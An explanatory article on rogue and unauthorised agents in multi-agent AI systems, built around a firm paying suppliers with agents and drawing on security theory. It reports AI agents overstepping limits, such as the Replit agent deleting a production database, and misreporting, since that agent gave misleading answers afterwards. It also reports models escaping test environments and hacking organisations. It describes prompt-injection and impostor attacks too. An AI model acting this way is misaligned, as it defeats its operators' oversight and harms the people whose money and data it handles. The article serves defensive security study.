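# Rogue and unauthorised AI agents in multi-agent systems, and the control of agents' authority

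## What counts as a rogue or unauthorised agent

A rogue AI agent is one that acts outside the authority its owner gave it. The word implies no motive, and the cause may be an attack, an error, or an action the software took that nobody asked for. An unauthorised agent is one that operates in a system it was never admitted to, or under an identity that is not its own. Both problems get worse in multi-agent systems, where two or more agents exchange messages, share data or assign one another tasks, because an agent can gain powers through other agents that nobody gave it directly. Security bodies define "rogue" differently, so two of them can report very different totals for the same year of events.

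An agent here is a large language model together with software that lets it work through a task in steps. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe three parts: the model, which plans; a "harness", which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it; and a "scaffold", which connects the model to particular tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system. The model plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent, even if it gives good answers.

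### A firm that pays its bills with agents

Suppose a firm runs three agents to pay its suppliers. A coordinator takes requests from the accounts department and splits them into jobs. An invoice reader opens incoming documents and extracts the amount, the payee and the bank details. A payments agent sends orders to the bank. The invoice reader and the payments agent are the coordinator's sub-agents, meaning they take work from it and return results to it. The firm is the principal of all three agents, the party they act for. A fourth agent belongs to a supplier, which uses it to submit invoices and chase late payments. The firm did not build that agent and cannot switch it off.

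The firm has what Reid and colleagues call singular governance over its own three agents, meaning that one organisation can inspect, alter or stop all of them. Once the supplier's agent joins, the firm has to rely on rules the two companies have agreed ("federated governance") or, if the agent arrives over the public internet, on whatever protections that infrastructure offers.

Before the bank acts on a request, its software has to establish who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). The payments agent proves its identity with a credential. In many systems this is a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. If the payments agent copies its token into a message to the coordinator, the coordinator can now make payments too, and its requests will look normal to the bank.

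Tokens travel in this way because agents delegate. The coordinator gives the payments agent some of its authority for one task, such as a single payment of £4,200 to one account. Ideally, the authority narrows at each step and never widens, and formal accounts of delegation start from this rule. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a scenario in which this fails. A programming assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a code-hosting site. During a handoff, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have had few powers. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and it uses the token to delete a private code repository or make it public. Security engineers call the coordinating agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its power for someone who has none. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), many agents also inherit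 the credentials of a person or another system, which makes it hard to work out afterwards who did what.

An agent's authority also differs from its ability. The payments agent's token might allow payments of up to £50,000 to any payee, because the bank offers no finer setting, even though the firm intends the agent to pay only approved invoices. The agent could then make payments it isn't authorised to make. The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. Here that might mean a token that works only for payees on an approved list.

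Least privilege narrows the gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what it is meant to do, but doesn't close it. Snyk's training page *Rogue agents* gives a fictional example in which an indexing agent should read only certain approved folders but has read permission for the whole document store. After taking in a document that recommends "broader coverage", it starts following links into other files. Each of these reads passes the access check. Snyk proposes a machine-readable statement of what the agent is for, which software would enforce alongside its permissions. Snyk sells security tools and has an interest in making the problem look large, but it acknowledges that most teams have never written such a statement for any system.

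The invoice example is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and does not reliably tell them apart. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes prompt injection as exploiting this confusion. The invoice reader processes text written by outsiders, any of whom can include a sentence meant for the agent. Sotiropoulos illustrates the danger with a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and when the user later asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments out of the organisation. The user clicks on nothing suspicious, and the assistant works with the user's own permissions throughout, so neither authentication nor authorisation checks block the attack.

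### Five cases

An unadmitted agent is one that nobody approved and that appears on no list. For example, an employee in accounts might connect their own agent to the shared invoice folder to get reminders about due dates. Such an agent may do no harm. An attacker can also bring in an unadmitted agent, and another agent can create one by starting a copy of itself. Unadmitted agents seem to be common, though the source for this gives no figure. In the press release for its list of agent risks, OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, quoted the list's co-lead, Keren Katz, as saying that companies already face attacks through agents, often without realising that agents are running in their environments.

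An impostor is different because the system misidentifies it as a known agent. For example, an agent might contact the coordinator and claim to be the supplier's. In a scenario from Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, an attacker registers a fake agent using a cloned descriptor, the file that describes an agent to other agents. The other agents accept the fake and begin sending it their coordination messages. Better authentication would stop this attack, but it would do much less against an impostor with a stolen bearer token, because the system checks only that the agent has the token.

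The firm's own invoice reader becomes a compromised agent if text in an invoice steers it into reporting an attacker's bank account as the supplier's. Identity checks won't detect this, because its credentials are valid. The invoice reader can't make payments itself, but the payments agent acts on its reports. A compromised agent's reach is the set of actions it can bring about, directly or through other agents, so the invoice reader's reach includes payments from the firm's bank account.

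An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker or any instruction to do so. For example, the payments agent might split an invoice above its limit into two payments below the limit, because its task was to get the invoice paid. OWASP's usual example is the 2025 incident at Replit, a company whose agents write software. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent invented a maintenance task for itself, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

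The last case, the forgotten agent, is probably the easiest to overlook. The firm replaced its invoice reader in the spring, but nobody revoked the old one's credentials, so it still logs in every night and reads the mailbox. Somebody admitted this agent to the system, and it is doing what they told it to do. It is dangerous because it still has access that it could misuse, or that a thief could exploit by stealing its token.

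These cases overlap. For instance, a thief who uses the forgotten agent's token is running an impostor. The cases also mix the question of whether an agent belongs in the system under the name it uses with the separate question of who or what controls it. The answer to one can be good even when the answer to the other is terrible.

### Two definitions

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed, and the review board included representatives of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European Commission. The list's tenth category is "Rogue Agents" (ASI10). In Sotiropoulos's summary, "compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals, collude, self-replicate, or hijack workflows". Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections, compromised components and gradual drift in behaviour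 as ways agents can reach that state.

Accounts of this category differ in emphasis. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes it through misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and gives the example of Replit, which involved no attacker. An academic summary, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), reduces the category to "rogue agent misalignment" and places the abuse of identity in delegation chains under a separate code, ASI03. Snyk's page says that ASI10-type risk covers the period after an agent's behaviour has started to drift, but not the intrusion that caused the drift. A broad reading fits most of these accounts, in which an agent that has stopped serving its purpose is rogue, with or without an attacker, while break-ins, stolen credentials and forged messages belong to other categories.

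The White House announced on 29 September, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), that an executive order was replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and US federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so an "SI agent" is an ordinary AI agent and the term doesn't imply superhuman ability. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use on official pages.

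In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued ten voluntary practices, including least privilege, for companies that train and test advanced agents. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies were responding to statements that summer from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Nobody had told the models to do so, and the existing terms for cyberattacks did not describe the incidents well.

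NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. According to a footnote, an action counts as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident, if the agent acts on an injected prompt or because someone deliberately built a backdoor into the model.

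The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system causes the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being asked. An unauthorised financial transaction can be a control incident without any hacking, and the payments agent's split invoice would fit that description.

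Applied to the firm, the two definitions give the following result.

| Case | OWASP's "rogue agents" (ASI10) | Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadmitted agent | Only if it behaves harmfully or deceptively | Only if it takes significant uninstructed actions |
| Impostor | Yes, on a broad reading, if malicious; the false identity itself belongs under ASI03 or ASI07 (insecure communication between agents) | No, if an attacker directs it |
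| Compromised member | Yes | No, because the attacker's directions count as instructions |
| Member exceeding its task uninstructed | Yes | Yes, if the action is significant and breaches the operator's limits |
| Forgotten agent with working credentials | No, until it drifts or someone misuses it | No, until it acts uninstructed |

Only the agent that exceeds its task clearly fits both OWASP's category and the agencies' definition. The forgotten agent fits neither, because OWASP's category describes behaviour and the agencies' definition describes an occurrence, while a live credential that nobody remembers is an ongoing condition. A firm would find such an agent by checking a list of its agents, since a count of incidents would not reveal it before it caused one.

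### What this does to the numbers

If attackers hijack the firm's invoice reader six times in one year and the payments agent twice splits a payment unprompted, the firm has had eight rogue-agent events under OWASP's category but two control incidents under the agencies' definition. If the firm then finds a perfect defence against prompt injection and nothing else changes, the OWASP count drops to two the next year and the count of control incidents stays at two. Comparing the first year's OWASP count with the second year's control incidents would therefore show a trend that does not exist.

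*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, sorts 451 incidents into OWASP's ten categories. Because 350 of the incidents have more than one code, the category totals add up to 964, more than twice the number of incidents. The registry's rule for ASI10 is also wider than most, since it includes "adversary-operated agent use". An attacker's own agent that does exactly what its owner wants can therefore count as rogue in the registry, while the American agencies would call the same actions instructed. The registry presents its codes as an index of mechanisms, not as a measure of how severe or widespread the risk is.

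The agencies' test also depends on facts that may be hard to establish. In Snyk's indexing example, the document that changed the agent's behaviour reads like an ordinary internal memo. If an attacker planted it, the agent's later actions were arguably instructed and there was no control incident. If a colleague wrote it in good faith about another project, no adversary was directing the agent, and its reading of the same files looks uninstructed. The logs of the agent's actions could be identical in both cases, so the classification would depend on the memo writer's intentions. Mixed cases are even harder to classify, because an agent compromised by prompt injection may go on to do things its attacker never asked for. The footnote's phrase "primary cause" allows for an incident to have more than one cause.

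Each definition suits the people who wrote it. A developer testing a new model needs to know what it does when nobody is attacking it, and counting hijackings would make that behaviour hard to see. Whoever is on duty when money starts leaving the firm's account will cut off the payments agent before investigating what instructions it received.

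## What theory says about authority and membership

Cutting off the payments agent stops the loss, but does not explain how an outside document caused money to move when the agent that read it had no access to the bank. Computer scientists studied this kind of problem in compilers and file systems in the 1970s. Researchers later studied the related problem of how a group of machines can reach a sound decision when some of them send false messages, or when one machine secretly poses as several. The main results are proofs, which apply to any system that meets their assumptions, including one built from language models, but do not show how often real systems fail.

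### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term in a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own code and could name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, the engineers had the compiler write to a file in SYSX and gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.

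The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler was allowed to write to SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy finds a fault in each of the obvious repairs. The compiler can't reject every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't reject every file in SYSX either, since some customers may have legitimate access to files there. A rule protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until the engineers added the permission.

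According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own special permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare then added a system call ("switch hats") for choosing between the two. This would have protected the billing information, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. Eventually, the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

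The firm's coordinator is in much the same position as the compiler. The firm gave it the power to order payments, but the bank details it uses come from a supplier's document, through the invoice reader. When it tells the payments agent to send £4,200, the request combines the firm's authority with an outsider's choice of account. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes the modern case similarly, as one where the agent has the authority but nobody intended this use of it. Unlike the compiler, which treated a file name only as a file name, a language model may also treat a sentence in the invoice as an order.

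Hardy mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse. Anyone who runs a program gives it their own authority, and a malicious program can use that authority against them. An employee who lets an agent work under their login takes the same risk.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight standard principles for limiting authority. The two that matter most here are least privilege and complete mediation. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

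Complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and the system can't safely rely on stored results of earlier permission checks. Suppose the firm revokes the credentials of its forgotten invoice reader. If the mail server stored last week's approval to save time, the agent can keep reading the mailbox until somebody clears that approval.

Neither principle fully deals with Hardy's case. The operating system checked the write to the billing file and correctly found that the compiler had permission. Least privilege would have saved the bills if the engineers had let the compiler write to no file in SYSX except the statistics file. But a customer could still have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. Likewise, the payments agent must be able to make payments, however narrow its permissions.

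Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended locks that need two keys, held by separate programs, organisations or people, so that no single accident or deception can open the lock. A firm might apply this by having a second agent approve each payment, though this gives less protection if the same invoice can deceive both agents.

### Whether a right can leak

Even when a firm has set its permissions carefully, it is hard to tell whether they can go wrong later. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Checking whether O'Hara has access now isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the list of people with access, or change who may change that list, and so on.

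In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman stated the question precisely. They described a system by an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (anything that can act) and a column for each object (anything it can act on). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects also have columns, since one subject can have rights over another. Without those columns, the firm's table might look like this.

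| | Invoice folder | Supplier list | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | read | read | order payments |
| Invoice reader | read | none | none |
| Payments agent | none | read | send payments |

The table changes through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a few basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. One command might let the owner of a file give any other subject the right to read it. A right "leaks" if some command can put it in a cell that did not contain it before. Leaks are often harmless, since all sharing counts as leaking. To get a useful answer, an analyst first removes the subjects that the owner trusts with the right, and then checks whether the remaining subjects could ever leak it. If no sequence of commands leads to a leak, the starting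 table is safe for that right.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape. The subject's rights to itself record the symbol on the square, and ownership links the squares in order. When the machine moves past the last square it has used, a command creates a new subject. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can tell for every protection system whether the right will leak.

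The endless tape depends on the power to create subjects. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can decide the safety question, though Harrison and colleagues expected procedures for some of the restricted cases to be too slow for practical use. The question is still undecidable for "monotonic" systems, which never remove a right or an object, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one about the difficulty of a restricted case and the other about the link between two versions of the safety question, but the main theorem still holds.

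The theorem rules out a universal checker, so a vendor who claims to offer one is wrong. People can still prove that a particular design is safe, or choose designs for which the proof is easy. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented such a design in the same year, with a safety test that runs in time proportional to the size of the system. The firm's three agents are also an easy case, because their rights are fixed and they cannot start new agents. If the coordinator can start helpers at any time and give them rights, the system has the power to create new agents, which the theorem's proof relies on. Whether anyone can then answer the firm's question depends on the exact rules for what rights a helper receives.

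### Capabilities

Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem was to have programs pass capabilities instead of file names. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use the object named on it. In Hardy's redesign, the compiler has a capability for the statistics file and uses it only when writing statistics. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the file that should receive it. A customer who knows the name of the billing file but has no capability for it cannot have the compiler write debugging output there. Because a capability both identifies the file and carries permission to write to it, the operating system never has to work out whose authority a request relies on.

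The firm could do something similar with payees by issuing a capability for a supplier's bank account when a human approves the supplier. The payments agent would accept only these capabilities, not account numbers typed into messages. (In networked systems, the capability is usually a cryptographically signed token.) A forged invoice could still contain the attacker's account number, but no agent could use that number to make a payment.

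Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, and warned that some systems that added them to older mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than of the advantages. Hardy had an interest in giving this advice, having worked for Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system. Even so, the advice is a problem for a firm whose mailbox, bank and document store all use ordinary access lists, because it would be adding capabilities to an older mechanism.

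A pure capability system removes the confusion Hardy described from the operating system, but when the deputy is a language model, the confusion returns inside the model. The compiler's programmers decided in advance which capability each line of code would use. A payments agent with capabilities for 300 approved suppliers chooses among them while it runs, partly on the basis of text that outsiders wrote. It can pay the wrong supplier, or pay the right one twice, using only valid capabilities.

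A thief may also be able to use a stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi tied each token to the identity of the agent that received it, which made a stolen token useless by itself. They acknowledge that an attacker who could also present the victim's identity could use it. Agents also pass authority on, and the firm may want to revoke it after several of them have copied it or acted on it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists revocation in that situation as an open problem. Another is preserving the original purpose of a request as one agent after another rewords it.

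### Attenuation and reach

Suppose authority passes down a chain, from the firm to the coordinator to a sub-agent. Write A(0) for the set of actions the firm may take, A(1) for the coordinator's set and A(2) for the sub-agent's. The chain obeys attenuation if

A(i+1) ⊆ A(i)

at every step, meaning that each agent may do only things that the one above it may do. It follows that nobody further down can have authority that the firm didn't have at the top, however long the chain gets.

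In the example, the firm may make any payment its bank allows. It lets the coordinator order payments of up to £50,000 to any payee. For one invoice, the coordinator gives the payments agent a token that permits one payment of £4,200 to one account. The coordinator may order that payment, and the firm may make any payment the coordinator may order, so attenuation holds. It also holds on the other branch, where the coordinator lets the invoice reader read only one folder.

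Reach needs a different calculation, because agents influence one another in ways that no permission records. Draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first can put text in front of the second that the second may act on. An agent's reach is its own authority together with the authority of every agent it can get to by following arrows:

R(x) = A(x) ∪ A(y₁) ∪ A(y₂) ∪ …

where the y's are all the agents that x can steer, directly or through others.

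The invoice reader has no payment tool, but it reports to the coordinator, which gives orders to the payments agent, so R(invoice reader) includes sending up to £50,000 to anyone. The supplier's agent has no authority inside the firm, but it can send text to the invoice reader, so it has the same reach with one more step. The payments agent also reports its results to the coordinator, so it can reach the invoice folder. All three of the firm's agents have identical reach, although their rows in the access matrix are quite different.

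If somebody hijacks the payments agent, the single-payment token limits the loss to £4,200, sent to the account named on it. The token offers little protection against a hijacked invoice reader, because the coordinator takes the amount and the account from the invoice reader's report and would issue a correctly attenuated token for a payment to the thief. Attenuation limits the agents that receive the narrowed authority, but does little to limit an agent whose reports determine how that authority narrows. To limit the damage a hijacked invoice reader can do, the firm has to take the payee from a source the invoice reader can't write to, such as the approved supplier list. The invoice reader could still cause overpayments to real suppliers, but those are much easier to reverse.

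Harrison and colleagues had an early version of this idea. In one of their examples, a subject may read a file "indirectly" through another subject that has the right to read it. Their command gives the first subject the right and then immediately removes it, so the table looks the same before and after. They still counted this as a leak, because in a real system the data would have moved before the right was removed.

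Some studies of agents count only the actions an agent can take itself, and leave out what other agents would do on its word. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells agent security, simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with an ordinary bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with their attenuated tokens, exactly the task it had received. This is a large reduction in what the sub-agent can do itself, but by the same count the firm's invoice reader could make no payments.

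Computing R(x) for a fixed set of agents is easy with any program that searches a network. Drawing the arrows is harder, because a shared folder or a common memory connects everyone who writes to it with everyone who reads it, and the firm may not have thought of it as a channel. An arrow shows only that influence is possible. The coordinator might notice that a supplier's bank details have changed and ask a human, so reach is an upper limit on the damage and does not measure how likely that damage is.

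### Agreement when some members lie

A firm that can't fully trust one agent might have several check each payment and act on the group's decision. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic analysis of such groups. In it, a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. Some of them, possibly including the commander, are traitors and may send anything to anyone. A solution has to guarantee that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the commander's order.

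If one of three generals is a traitor and messages are unsigned, no rule can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the order was to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have given them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases and can't tell which is true, so the only safe rule is to obey the commander. Lieutenant 2 follows the same rule for the same reason. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats.

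Larger groups inherit the problem. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f of them, and a single traitor among the three would then control at most f parts. They would have solved the three-general problem, which has no solution. A group of n members can therefore cope with f traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group therefore needs four members to tolerate one traitor, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. Four are enough for one traitor because each lieutenant can tell the other two what it heard from the commander and then follow the majority of the three values it has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true values and only one false one. If the commander lies, the lieutenants are all loyal and have the same three values, so they all decide the same way.

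Lamport and colleagues proved that if generals sign their messages, the loyal ones can agree however many traitors there are. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection. A lieutenant then can't misreport the commander's order, and a commander who signs two conflicting orders is exposed as soon as the lieutenants compare them. With up to f traitors, messages may have to pass through f + 1 generals before all the loyal ones can be sure.

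The generals can agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor can feed in a meaningless value, and their method guarantees only that every processor uses the same value. Ten agents could all agree on the bank account in a forged invoice. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which a database agent takes the folder name "active" to mean that the files are disposable, and orders the deletion of the only working backups. A consensus protocol that was working correctly would copy this command to every machine.

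Signatures also don't prevent hostile agents from swaying a vote. If the agents vote on whether an invoice is genuine, signatures prove who cast each vote, but the hostile votes still count. Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can change a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice "could be called bad". This may be reasonable for battle plans, but whether an invoice is forged has a correct answer even when the vote is close. If 12 of 20 honest agents correctly call it a forgery and the other 8 are fooled, 5 hostile votes are enough to get it paid, by 13 to 12.

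### One attacker with many names

All of this assumes that the group knows how many members it has. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) examined the case where it doesn't. He separates entities, the participants that really exist, from identities, the names under which they appear. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. Cryptographic keys don't prevent this, because although nobody else can use a name derived from a key, its owner can generate more keys to get more names.

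If an attacker adds 9 false identities to a group of 20 honest agents using unsigned messages, the group has 29 members and needs 3 × 9 + 1 = 28, so the guarantee still holds. With 10 false identities, the group has 30 members but needs 31, so the guarantee fails. In general, h honest members can tolerate at most (h − 1)/2 false ones. If the messages are signed and the members vote, an attacker needs 20 false identities to tie a unanimous vote by the 20 honest agents. Adding 10 or 20 identities is not very difficult if each one only requires starting another copy of an agent.

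Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a group can try to require computing work for each one. It might set every applicant a computational puzzle at the same moment, assuming that one machine can't solve many at once. Douceur proved that an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can still pass as 50 members, and that if the group tests applicants one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine to create as many identities as it likes.

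Letting members vouch for newcomers makes things worse in some ways. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, three colluding identities can admit an unlimited number of others. If 20 honest agents each test newcomers on their own schedule and any four can admit one by vouching for it, a single attacker with ordinary resources can pass the tests of five separate groups of four and obtain five identities. A system built to survive when a third of its identities are bad would then survive only if fewer than about one in fifteen of its real participants were bad.

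Douceur concludes that, without an authority, a Sybil attack is always possible except under conditions that no large network could meet, such as participants having nearly equal resources and everyone being tested at the same time. He proves the lemmas, but his claim that no large network could meet these conditions is a judgement about practice, which seems sound for agents that meet over the public internet. It matters less inside the firm, which set up its own three agents and can count them.

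Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. One storage network that Douceur discusses identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature for the internet would have unintentionally removed much of the protection this gave. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but the certifier has to ensure that each entity gets exactly one identity. An agent registry that checked only for a valid key would not ensure this, because an attacker could register many times with different keys.

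### Groups of language models

Lamport and colleagues placed no limits on what traitors might do, but they needed the loyal members to be predictable. They wrote that majority voting between computers relies on the assumption that all working processors give the same output for the same input. Two copies of a language model can read the same invoice and disagree, even when neither is faulty. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that outsiders can't easily verify a model's reasoning, and concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language-model agents.

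Members can still use a Byzantine protocol to make sure that they all have the same list of votes, because ordinary software can run it, but they can no longer infer from a majority that the answer is right. Running the protocol in software may also matter more than it appears, since *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) found that when the models themselves ran the discussion, one bad member was enough to wreck it, mostly by preventing any decision.

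Some designers use a weaker bound because they expect mistakes rather than malice. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as non-malicious faults and takes a majority vote of 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f errors, so three agents can tolerate one error where the Byzantine bound requires four. This is reasonable if trusted software counts the votes and no more than f agents are wrong at once. It doesn't protect against an agent that sends conflicting messages to different agents, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats honest error and hostile behaviour as indistinguishable to the other members.

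The larger difficulty is knowing f. He and Yu write that classical fault tolerance assumes independent failures, and that this is unsafe for models of the same family, because a bias in the training data or a weakness in the prompt can make them all fail identically. The 3f + 1 theorem itself doesn't require independence, since it holds whenever at most f members are bad, for whatever reason. But independence justifies the belief that f is small. Suppose seven agents, enough to tolerate two failures, each misjudge one invoice in ten. If they err independently, three or more will be wrong on about 2.6% of invoices. If they are copies that always err together, all seven will be wrong on 10%, the same error rate as a single agent.

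Real models fall between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models about 1,000 items and estimated that the panel carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors had been independent. Under the Byzantine bound, a group of nine can tolerate only two bad members.

Using models from different companies is an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much it should help. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ measures the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

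p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept one false claim in ten, the chance that both accept the same false claim is 1% plus ρ times 9%, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families, using one method of reading the models' internal states. At those correlations, switching to a checker from another family would cut shared errors in the example from 4.2% to 3.3%. The measured benefit with that method was about as small, with shared errors falling from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker is probably more useful than one from a different family.

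*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, however, that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Better models therefore make fewer errors, but a second model is less likely to catch them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of the three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The exact figure may not hold for models newer than GPT-4o or for tasks other than forecasting, such as checking invoices.

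These experiments measured mistakes made without an attacker. An attacker can search for a text that fools a particular model, and that text will probably fool other copies that read it. He and Yu list this as a threat because agents that check a request have to read it, including any instructions hidden inside. One document could compromise every member. If the firm's second approver is another copy of the model that made the first decision, requiring two approvals is close to requiring one. Without better evidence about checkers from the same family, He and Yu treat the checkers' failures as highly or even perfectly correlated.

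Agents that start other agents raise a different problem, because the number of members, n, can change. A group with 20 honest members and 9 hostile ones is within the bound, since fewer than a third are hostile. If one hostile member starts a copy of itself and the copy counts as a member, 10 of the 30 members are hostile and the guarantee no longer holds, even though no new attacker got in. Yang and colleagues argue that for such systems, a claim like "safe if fewer than a third are malicious" is incomplete unless it specifies who counts as a member and what trust a newly started agent inherits.

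One possible rule would give each principal a single vote, however many agents it runs. An attacker would then gain nothing by starting copies of an agent. Somebody would still have to check that principals are separate, and an attacker could set up shell companies to pose as several. But a company costs more to create than a copy of an agent, and creating one leaves a record.

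## Attack experiments on how a hostile agent gains authority

Researchers build small multi-agent systems and attack them to measure how often they fail in the ways that theory allows. The results are hard to compare because one team may record stolen data and another a changed plan. In their survey, Yang and colleagues propose a common way to describe such attacks, tracing each one from the attacker's starting position, through the points where it crosses between parts of the system, to the resulting failure.

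### Where an attack starts and what it crosses

An attacker can start from four positions. An external attacker controls only content or services outside the system, such as an invoice in the firm's mailbox. A user-level attacker works through a login that the system accepts. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the software that routes their messages. The position alone doesn't determine the damage, because two attackers in the same position may be able to alter very different things.

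From there, the attack crosses one or more of six interfaces, which might look like this in the firm that pays its suppliers with agents.

| Interface | What happens there | Example in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A user, agent, document or message enters the system | An invoice arrives in the mailbox |
| Message transfer | One agent's output reaches another | The invoice reader reports bank details to the coordinator |
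| State propagation | Saved information affects later work | The coordinator saves the new bank details for next month |
| Authority transfer and action | An agent delegates or uses a power | The payments agent sends £4,200 |
| Collective commitment | Several outputs become one decision | Two agents approve a payment |
| Detection and intervention | Someone or something monitors, blocks or reverses an action | A monitor holds the payment |

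A forged invoice starts outside the system and passes through admission, message transfer, and authority transfer and action. Each step can look correct by itself even though the system ends up paying a thief. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure, one of seven kinds of failure in their scheme. It occurs when an instruction or a delegated power passes between agents and has effects outside its original purpose or scope.

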